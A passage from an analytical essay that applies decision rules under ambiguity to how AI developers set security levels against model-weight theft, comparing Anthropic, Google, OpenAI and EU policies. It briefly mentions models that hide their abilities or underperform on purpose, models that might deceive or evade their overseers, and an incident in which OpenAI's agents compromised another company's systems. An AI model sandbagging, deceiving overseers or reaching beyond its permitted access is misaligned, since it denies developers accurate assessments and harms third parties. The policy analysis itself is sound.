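where p is the developer's probability for each outcome, q is the opponent's, and θ sets the size of the penalty. The second sum is the relative entropy. Solving for the opponent's best q gives a simpler formula for the same value:

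θ × ln(Σ p × e^(loss / θ)).

The next table uses the baseline forecast and a θ of 100.

| Level | Expected loss | D's probability after the opponent's changes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | 12.5 | 58% | 94.2 |
| SL3 | 9.5 | 16% | 23.6 |
| SL4 | 12.5 | 2.6% | 13.2 |
| SL5 | 60.5 | 1.2% | 60.5 |

The developer chooses SL4. Against SL3, the opponent raises D's probability from 1% to 16%, which raises the expected loss to about 55, and the penalty subtracts about 31. Against SL4, a theft in outcome D does much less expected damage, so a large change isn't worth the penalty. When the developer applied Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule to its range, the 10% forecast was the worst for all four levels. With the penalty, the worst forecast varies by level and is most pessimistic for the levels most exposed to D.

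The developer's choice depends on the size of the penalty, θ. When θ is above about 224, the penalty is so large that the opponent barely changes the forecast, and the developer chooses SL3, as it would under the expected-loss rule. When θ is below about 11, the opponent can change the forecast almost freely, and the developer chooses SL5, as it would under maximin. For values in between, the developer chooses SL4.

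Most people have no opinion about θ, but they can judge the forecasts it implies. The statistician I. J. Good recommended in 1952 that anyone using a worst-case rule check whether the worst case is plausible. A θ of 100 is slightly too low by that standard, because the 16% it implies is outside the developer's own range. Raising θ to about 125 brings the opponent's probability for D against SL3 just under 10%. The rule still chooses SL4, with a value of 13.0 compared with 18.3 for SL3.

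*Risk ambiguity and misspecification* distinguishes ambiguity about which model in a family is right from the worry that all of them are wrong. The range of 0.2% to 10% expresses only the first kind of doubt. A developer might also suspect that its four outcomes poorly describe what can happen, and a range of probabilities for D doesn't account for that.

### Why a fat tail breaks this rule

The formula contains e^(loss / θ), which grows exponentially with the loss. If damage has no upper limit and a Pareto tail, its probability shrinks only as a power of its size, too slowly to offset that growth. The sum is then infinite at every security level that leaves any chance of theft, so the rule can't rank those levels.

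This is because when the opponent moves a small probability to an outcome with enormous damage, the expected loss rises in proportion to the damage, while the penalty rises only with the logarithm of how unlikely the developer thought that outcome was. Under a Pareto distribution, making the damage ten times as large multiplies the opponent's gain by ten but adds only a fixed amount to the penalty, per unit of probability moved. The opponent can therefore do unlimited harm by choosing a sufficiently extreme outcome. This is true however large θ is and for any tail index, even when the average damage is finite.

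The example avoids this because its damage stops at 1,000, but that limit then strongly affects the choice. Suppose we add an outcome with damage of 10,000 and a probability of one in 10,000, taken from outcome A. The average damage rises only from 25 to 26, and the expected-loss rule still selects SL3. With a θ of 100, however, SL4's value rises from 13.2 to about 127 while SL5's stays near 61, so the developer moves to SL5. A developer that expects fat tails should probably not use this rule unless it has a good argument for a particular limit on damage.

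### Who sets the range of forecasts

Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, lowering the top of the range from 10% to 2% would move the developer from SL4 to SL3 and cut its security costs by 8 units. Managers who want to train quickly therefore have a reason to argue for 2%, and a security team that wants a bigger budget has a reason to argue for 10%. A sensible precaution is to agree on the range before anyone works out which level it implies.

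Stating a probability as a range is not unusual. When the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change calls a result "likely", it means a probability of 66% to 100%. Sunstein points out that ranges lie on a continuum, from nearly a known risk (1.99% to 2%) to close to complete ignorance (1% to 99%). The developer's range is fairly narrow in percentage points, but its highest probability is 50 times its lowest, and that ratio matters when the damage is so large.

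A developer could also copy its range from other companies or from surveys of experts. Sunstein quotes John Maynard Keynes, who listed this among the ways people cope when they have no basis for a probability. He said they know their own judgement is worthless, so they rely on everyone else's. Keynes thought such habits were liable to collapse. If five developers all use 10% because the first one did, their agreement is not evidence that 10% is right.

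Comparing forecasts with results could help constrain the range, but the comparison would have to include outcomes other than D. Suppose each training run had the same chance of producing a model like D. A developer would need 29 runs without such a model to reject a probability of 10% at the usual 5% significance level, and 119 to reject 2.5%. By then the models would have changed so much that the early runs would be little help in predicting the next one.

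It could instead pool many questions about AI progress. Suppose its forecasters gave a range of 0.2% to 10% for each of 200 past questions, such as whether a model would pass a particular security test by a given date. If the ranges were right, between zero and about 20 of the events should have happened. If 30 happened, the tops of the ranges were probably too low, since the chance of 30 or more happening would be below 2% if the events were independent and each had a 10% chance. Forecasters could pass this check by always answering "0% to 100%", so the developer would also have to reward narrow ranges.

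This would test whether the forecasters tend to be overconfident, but not whether they are right about D. It is still worth doing, because experts' forecasts for benchmarks such as MATH were far too low. A developer whose own forecasters have a similar record should raise the top of its range, which largely determines the choice under most of these rules.

### When a free test is unwelcome

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein published the best-known criticism of ambiguity aversion in 2009. They think people who choose as Ellsberg described are misapplying a habit that works well in ordinary life, where someone who offers a bet with unknown odds may have rigged it. They also argue that ambiguity-averse people behave absurdly over time, for instance by refusing free information.

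This can happen in the following version of the example. The developer is sure that D's probability is 2%. It can run a free test on an early checkpoint and thinks high and low scores are equally likely, but it doesn't know how to interpret the score. A low score could mean that the model is weak, or that it is strong and hiding its abilities. D is possible only after a high score under one forecast and only after a low score under another, and the other forecasts are in between.

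Before the test, SL3 has an expected loss of 12.5 under every forecast and SL4 has 13.5, so the developer prefers SL3. After either score, D's probability could be anything from 0% to 4%. At 4%, the expected losses are 18.4 for SL3 and 15.5 for SL4, so a developer following Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule switches to SL4 whatever the score. It can foresee this switch before the test, when it still thinks SL4 is worse by about 1 unit. It would therefore accept an additional loss of up to that amount to avoid seeing the result.

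Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, traces the extra pessimism to updating each forecast separately and then looking at the worst, which introduces a belief that wasn't in the original set. After a high score, the developer fears that high scores indicate danger, and after a low score it fears that low scores do. Together, these fears imply that D has a probability of 4%, which the developer ruled out at the start.

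In Lim's example, an official must decide whether to adopt a policy after seeing a study of another population. The policy's effect there is either −2 or 2, with equal probability, and its effect in the official's population is within 1 of that. The official also believes that the average effect in their own population is zero, so adopting the policy has an expected loss of zero under every forecast. The study correctly identifies the effect in the population it covers with probability p. If the official updates each forecast and judges adoption by the worst one, the average worst-case loss from adopting is 2p − 1, which is zero for a useless study and 1 for a perfect one. Better evidence therefore makes the policy look worse on average, even though a favourable result makes it look better.

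Lim proves that updating brings in no outside beliefs only if the ambiguity is limited to things the data can't settle and if the decision maker's beliefs in one case don't restrict its beliefs in another. The official's average of zero and the developer's total of 2% are both restrictions of this kind.

The economist Marciano Siniscalchi replied to Al-Najjar and Weinstein that avoiding information is a reasonable trade-off. Information is still valuable under ambiguity, but so is sticking to a plan, and seeing the test result makes that harder. If the developer could bind itself to SL3, it would have no reason to avoid the test.

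Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed another solution, enlarging the set of forecasts at the start until it contains every combination that updating could produce. Economists call such a set rectangular. The developer's set would then include a total probability of 4% for D, so it would choose SL4 before the test and keep it afterwards. The developer would be consistent, but only because it took seriously a forecast it had good reason to reject. Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, warn that this enlargement can make the decision problem degenerate when the decision maker also worries that all its models are wrong.

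The objection about information is serious for security, because testing is the main way a developer learns what it has built. It means that a developer using one of these rules should work out in advance what it would do after each test result, but it doesn't justify using a single forecast that nobody believes.

### Will the default survive the tests?

This example uses the earlier range of 0.2% to 10% and assumes the developer knows how accurate its test is. The test raises an alarm for 90% of models like D and for 10% of all others. The developer can still change its security level at the costs in the original table, and nobody has stolen anything yet.

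| Test result | Range for D | SL3's largest expected loss | SL4's | SL5's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0.02% to 1.2% | 10.2 | 12.7 | 60.5 |
| Alarm | 1.8% to 50% | 154.3 | 60.8 | 70.2 |

The developer keeps SL4 after an alarm and moves down to SL3 otherwise. It would have made the same plan before training, because the forecast that starts at 10% is the worst one both before the test and after either result. If it has already built SL4 and can't recover the money, moving down saves only running costs and research time, so it may prefer to stay at SL4.

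*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* shows that a plan based on a single forecast remains the best one after any result, which is an advantage of the expected-loss rule, but that plans based on several forecasts often don't. Minimax regret has the same problem. Suppose 550 of 1,000 patients recover with an old treatment and 99 of 100 recover with a new one. A standard minimax-regret rule selects the old treatment, because 1,000 × (0.55 − 0.5) = 50 is greater than 100 × (0.99 − 0.5) = 49. Few doctors would follow the rule here, although the case is extreme, because the rule assumes a trial that assigns patients by tossing a fair coin, which would almost never produce such uneven groups.

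The proposed check is to find a forecast under which the plan would be best, update it with the data, and ask whether anyone could believe the result. In the treatment example, the two recovery rates differ by about 2.3 percentage points under every such forecast, but by 44 points in the data, with a standard error of about 2.

Another example is closer to a developer's situation. An official has two studies of a policy, one from a population much like the official's own and one from a less similar population. Under certain conditions, the minimax-regret rule uses only the more similar study. Suppose that study finds an effect of −0.05 and the other finds 5, each with a standard error of 1. The rule rejects the policy, but the policy probably works. The effects in the less similar population and the official's are assumed to differ by at most 2, so even after subtracting that difference and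 the margin for sampling error, the estimate is 5 − 1.96 − 2 = 1.04. A developer could make the same mistake if it promised to raise its security only after an alarming result on a test of AI research ability, and then saw an extremely high score on a hacking test.

*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* recommends planning backwards. The developer first decides how it would judge each possible test result, for example by the worst forecast that the result doesn't rule out. It then estimates how likely each result is and chooses the plan with the lowest average of those worst-case losses. This requires probabilities for the test results but not for the capability outcomes. The developer may have a better basis for estimating the test-result probabilities because it has seen how earlier models scored.

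With the test that the developer couldn't interpret, this method leads to SL4 from the start, at a cost of about 1 unit compared with SL3. With the test it understands, the method leads to SL4 after an alarm and SL3 otherwise. In both cases, the developer can use the method only to choose the level in force after the test, and until then it still faces the full range of 0.2% to 10%.

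## Which rules existing policies resemble

AI developers and regulators rarely name a decision rule. The largest developers publish schedules that match capabilities to protections. In the example, such a schedule would assign SL2 to outcome A, SL3 to B, SL4 to C and SL5 to D. A developer that knows the outcome can follow the schedule. Until then it needs a rule, and the best clues to its rule are when it starts the protection, what it does if its tests are inconclusive, and how much it is willing to pay. Any match between a policy and a rule is an interpretation, which the organization that wrote the policy might reject.

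### Capabilities and levels

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, but OpenAI (2026) wrote in a separate May document about its legal duties that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

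| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic's advice to the industry | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 or stronger | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Level 2+ | High controls |
| Help experts develop new weapons of this kind | ASL-3 or stronger | Roughly SL4 | – | Halt until a Critical standard exists |
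| Greatly assist cyberattacks | – | – | Level 2+ | High controls, or halt if Critical |
| Substantially speed up AI research | – | – | SL3 | High controls |
| Fully automate AI research | Security projects, no fixed level | Roughly SL4 | SL4 | Halt until a Critical standard exists |

(The companies word their thresholds differently, so the rows match only approximately.)

ASL-3, a level on Anthropic's own scale of AI Safety Levels, differs from RAND's SL3 because it isn't meant to stop some of the insiders that SL3 should stop. Google's level 2+ is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. OpenAI's High controls include strict limits on access, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits, but OpenAI doesn't name a RAND level or specify how strong an attacker the controls should stop.

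None of the three companies requires SL5, and SL4 appears only as a recommendation. Anthropic can't commit to SL4 on its own, for reasons that depend on its competitors. Google says that the whole field must adopt SL4, but allows itself to continue with less if it judges its existing security adequate. Anthropic would also adjust the level to the strongest likely thieves not bound by a credible safety agreement, so a treaty that bound the major states could lower it.

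Under the EU's Code of Practice, each developer sets a security goal that specifies which attackers it will defend against and takes account of the model's "current and expected capabilities". Developers may introduce the measures in stages as the model becomes more capable, and they are exempt if the model is less capable than one that anyone can download. The March 2025 draft named RAND's SL3 as a minimum, but the final Code leaves the level to the developer.

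### When the protection starts

Anthropic once chose a protection level before it had assessed the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that tests had shown Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be safely below the threshold for helping people with basic training make weapons, but improving. Anthropic then decided to give its next, most advanced model ASL-3 protection even if it had not yet established that the model needed it. It wanted to be ready before the protection became necessary and expected to need practice.

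That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on the tests, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it behaved differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic still didn't know whether the model had crossed the threshold but couldn't rule it out, so it activated ASL-3 in May 2025. It ruled out the need for ASL-4. Anthropic kept testing and said it might return to the lower level if the results allowed.

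The activation involved more than 100 new security controls. For example, employees now needed a second person's approval to access the weights, and Anthropic began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Just over 5% of Anthropic's staff worked on security or closely related tasks.

Anthropic was cautious about when to raise its security level, but in the same month it became less cautious about which thieves ASL-3 should stop. The standard had previously covered all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. According to the change log in its current policy, Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders, a group that includes any employee who could request access to systems that process the weights. It argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one by tricking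 the model into ignoring its safeguards than through theft. But a thief who published the weights would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model, so the argument works only if such a theft is unlikely.

OpenAI's policy is the most explicit about forecasts. It requires extra safeguards during development for any model that has reached the Critical level or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. It also requires High security controls for a model that helps researchers as much as a good mid-career engineer would, partly so that OpenAI has time to make enough progress on security before a later model can automate research completely.

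The policy was first seriously tested in August 2026, when OpenAI tightened security because it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. By 18 August it required its strictest safeguards for all work involving Astra, and much of that work was still on hold until staff could move it to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the higher standards brought "great cost and delays" to research. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its systems, and it estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Part of the delay came instead from an incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that OpenAI confirmed Astra was Critical on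 1 September and released it two days later.

OpenAI therefore acted on a possible danger 25 days before it settled the question, but only after the weights existed. Its policy also called for a halt in development until it had specified a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version of the policy, had objected that OpenAI had not yet decided how to respond to Critical capabilities. In practice, OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new controls. Its announcements list many of the controls but don't name a RAND level, so outsiders can't tell whether the controls come close to SL4.

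Google relies more on measuring capability first. It assesses a new model before releasing it outside the company and checks later versions when they finish a round of training. It also sets alert thresholds to flag models that may reach a dangerous capability before the next full assessment. When a model triggers an alert, Google examines it more closely and prepares a response plan. If Google concludes that the danger is still distant, it may simply raise the threshold.

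An alert could give Google weeks or months of warning, which is enough time to restrict access to the weights but not to construct a shielded building or redesign a chip. Google says it may wait until a model reaches the threshold to decide on specific protections, because it can't always predict what will be appropriate. It applies its ordinary security to every model and says this often exceeds the recommended minimum.

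The EU Code is closest to the problem of choosing a default, because a developer can know an untrained model's "expected" capabilities only by forecasting them, which the Code separately requires. The Code also lets developers stage measures, so a developer could begin a run at SL4 and move to SL5 before saving the late checkpoints. This is sensible if SL5 is ready to switch on, but a developer that uses staging as a reason to put off building SL5 may not have it ready in time.

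### The closest rules

| Policy | What triggers more security | When it acts | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 activation | A danger it can't rule out | Before it finishes assessing the model | Maximin over the outcomes it can't rule out |
| Anthropic's current plan | Its own review of risks and benefits | Every three to six months, with ASL-3 as a floor | Expected loss |
| Google's framework | An alert, then a capability threshold | Mostly after tests | Expected loss, without numbers |
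| OpenAI's framework | High or Critical capability, measured or forecast | During development | A limit on the largest loss |
| The EU Code | Current and expected capabilities | Before and during training | None; the developer chooses |

Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 is consistent with both maximin and the expected-loss rule. At the time, Anthropic could not exclude an outcome like B but had excluded anything that needed stronger protection. If the developer in the example lists only A and B, maximin selects SL3. With the example's losses, the expected-loss rule selects SL3 only if B is more likely than not. But the ASL-3 threshold concerned biological weapons, and if a theft in B did ten times as much damage as the example assumes, a probability above 5% would be enough.

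Anthropic's approach to security beyond ASL-3 is better evidence. In a post explaining its policy change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had introduced ASL-3 at a reasonable cost, but that stronger protection might be impossible without collective action. It took a fairly cheap precaution but declined to promise a much more expensive one. Maximin would justify the expensive precaution too, as long as it reduced the largest loss by more than it cost. This pattern fits the expected-loss rule or minimax regret better, since both count what the developer would waste on a harmless model. Anthropic must also explain in its Risk Reports, which it now publishes every three to six months, whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, although it doesn't have to quantify either.

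Google comes closest to explaining its levels in terms of the likelihood of theft, the damage it would cause and the burden of security. It recommends only level 2+ for models that greatly assist cyberattacks, even though states might want to steal them. It reasons that automated defences and changes in people's behaviour could limit the harm after a theft, so stronger security would probably not be worth the "costs to innovation". It accepts those costs for a model that can automate AI research because the damage could be catastrophic.

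Google's argument about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is weaker. It expects a model that could help build them to be most useful to groups with low to medium resources, which it thinks are unlikely to be capable of stealing the model. But a more capable thief could steal the weights and sell or publish them. Google acknowledges that a leak could be highly damaging but still recommends level 2+.

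Google calls its general principle proportionality, meaning that protections should be in proportion to the risk. The expected-loss rule has the same aim, but Google publishes no probabilities or damage estimates, so someone who thought its recommended level for cyberattacks was too low would not know which assumptions to challenge.

OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This resembles a rule discussed under maximin, in which the developer considers only levels whose largest loss is within some limit and must stop development if no level qualifies. For example, a limit of 50 would rule out all four levels in the original table, because even SL5 has a loss of 80 in outcome D. The table has no row for not training the model, but a developer always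 has that option, and a strict limit will sometimes require it.

Under a similar, earlier version of its policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its protections kept the risk below an acceptable level. The current version keeps such a standard only in its advice to the industry, under which a developer should make "a strong argument" that theft of its weights won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely.

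### Who has to prove what

A developer that raises security because it cannot rule out a danger reverses the usual burden of proof. Usually, someone must prove that a model is dangerous before the developer pays for more security. Here, the developer must prove that the model is safe enough for the lower level, so an inconclusive test raises the security level instead of leaving it unchanged.

Until October 2024, Anthropic's policy used tests chosen in advance, with a sixfold buffer to allow for progress between tests. Anthropic then replaced these tests with a requirement to show that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. It explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that nobody yet knew how large a buffer to require.

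A developer can almost never reduce a probability to zero, so "cannot rule it out" is incomplete as a rule unless it specifies how small a probability counts as ruling something out. None of the three companies gives a number. The example shows what that number should depend on. Suppose the model will turn out to be either harmless or dangerous in one particular way. The expected-loss rule then selects each security level once the probability of the dangerous outcome passes the value below.

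| Dangerous outcome | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 50% | Never | Never |
| C | 10% | 40% | Never |
| D | 1% | 4% | 62.5% |

These values come from dividing the thresholds of 10, 40 and 625 by the damage in each outcome. If a developer ignored probabilities below 5%, its cutoff would be about right for choosing SL4 against outcome D but far too low for choosing SL5. If it demanded 95% confidence that the model was dangerous, it would wait too long in every case, since no threshold in the table is above 62.5%. The numbers are invented, but in general the standard of proof should be lower when the damage is greater and higher when the protection costs more, so a single standard can't suit every step.

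Evidence can also stay inconclusive for a long time. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" for biological weapons. Its models pass most of the quick tests it can run, so it can't make a strong case that they are safe, but passing those tests doesn't show that they are dangerous either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study finishes, developers have more powerful models.

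In this situation, a developer that has to prove safety will keep the stronger protection indefinitely. That is tolerable for SL3, which costs 2 units in the example, but much less so for SL5, which costs 60. Anthropic also found that its uncertainty was a good enough reason to protect its own models but a weak argument for persuading governments and other companies to do the same.

Google mostly puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is dangerous. If its assessment finds that a model has not reached a threshold, Google treats the risk as acceptable, although the alert thresholds add some safety margin. The exception is the threshold for models that might deceive or evade their overseers, which applies when Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". That threshold has no fixed security level.

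The burden of proof also affects how hard a developer looks for danger. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report that Anthropic changed its policy partly because the old version gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since the declaration would trigger very costly measures or even a pause. A developer that must prove safety has a better reason to test, because an untested model gets the stronger protection, but it also has a reason to choose tests that make the model look less capable. OpenAI tries to limit this by treating its results as a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model seems to be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI will either work around that or assume a cautious upper estimate of its abilities.

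### How rivals change the loss table

Anthropic's main reason for no longer promising stronger security on its own is a collective action problem, in which each company acts sensibly given what the others do, but the result is worse for everyone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to improve its protections while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to plan for.

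In the loss table, fast rivals add to the losses from security, because a delay could let a less careful company reach outcome D first. As discussed under maximin, a 3-percentage-point increase in this risk would cancel SL5's advantage over SL4 in outcome D. It would take an increase of about 19 points to cancel SL4's much larger advantage over SL3.

Rivals with weak security also reduce the benefit of strong security, because a thief can steal a similar model from them instead. If the thief gets an equally dangerous model elsewhere with probability r, the developer's own security matters only in the remaining cases, which is equivalent to multiplying the damage by 1 − r. In outcome D, SL5 stops being the best level when r passes 37.5%, but SL4 remains better than SL3 until r reaches 96%. In this example, careless rivals are a good reason to drop from SL5 to SL4, but a poor reason to go lower.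 Real numbers could differ, but a developer that uses the argument to avoid SL4 should say how much delay and how many thefts from rivals it expects.

The EU's exemption covers the case in which r is 100%, since nobody needs to steal a model that is weaker than one they can download. This is outcome A, where the cheapest level is best. A developer can rely on the exemption only if it knows how the finished model will compare with open ones. It should compare their dangerous abilities specifically, because a model that is weaker overall could still be better at designing a weapon.

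Google and OpenAI both let their protections depend partly on what rivals do. Google may accept a lower security level than it recommends if its security matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. That keeps Google from being the easiest target, but if every company used the same test, they could all stay at SL2 and still pass. OpenAI sets stricter conditions for reducing its safeguards. It must confirm that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival.

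Extending the example to two developers shows why developers can get stuck. Both are identical, know their models will be in outcome D, and must choose SL4 or SL5. A theft from either does 1,000 units of damage, a second theft adds nothing, and the developers share the damage equally. If both choose SL4, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9² = 19%, so each loses 10 + 0.19 × 500 = 105. The table shows one developer's loss for each combination.

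| Its own level | If the rival chooses SL4 | If the rival chooses SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| SL4 | 105 | 69 |
| SL5 | 119 | 79.8 |

Each developer loses less by choosing SL4, whatever the other does. Both therefore choose SL4 and lose 105, although they would lose only 79.8 if both chose SL5. No decision rule that a developer applies to its own losses will fix this, because the other developer bears half the damage. A regulator could require SL5 of both, or each developer could promise to adopt it if the other does.

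Anthropic has made promises of the second kind for models that can automate AI research. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their protections and delay its own work until it can do so. It will also delay while it has a clear lead. If a single competitor adopts a better protection at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

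Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong protections and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Now it begins with weaker protections and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs, or if it is clearly ahead. In the two-company example, two developers following the old policy would start at SL5, while two following the new one would start at SL4 and wait for each other.

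They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting that accompanies them. A pause by Anthropic would have credibly signaled that it considered the danger serious, and admitting to high risk in a report that justifies a release will not have the same effect. If collective action is the real problem, they add, Anthropic should push harder for regulation, and it could have made more promises that don't depend on anyone else, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

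Their overall view is still more favourable than their first reaction. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and the old policy already had an escape clause in a footnote. They think it is better to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise the company would not keep. Anthropic has not reduced any existing protection, and its Risk Reports now cover some models it uses only internally.

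That is a good defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it doesn't show that the weights will be as safe. Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to develop stronger safeguards, so even a promise it might have broken could have made it more secure. Anthropic has replaced that promise with a public roadmap that includes research into unusually strong security, but it describes the roadmap's contents as goals, not hard commitments.

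The conditional promises also depend on knowing how well rivals protect their weights. Companies keep much of this information secret for good reasons, and Anthropic disputed even the outside security reviews reported in December 2026.
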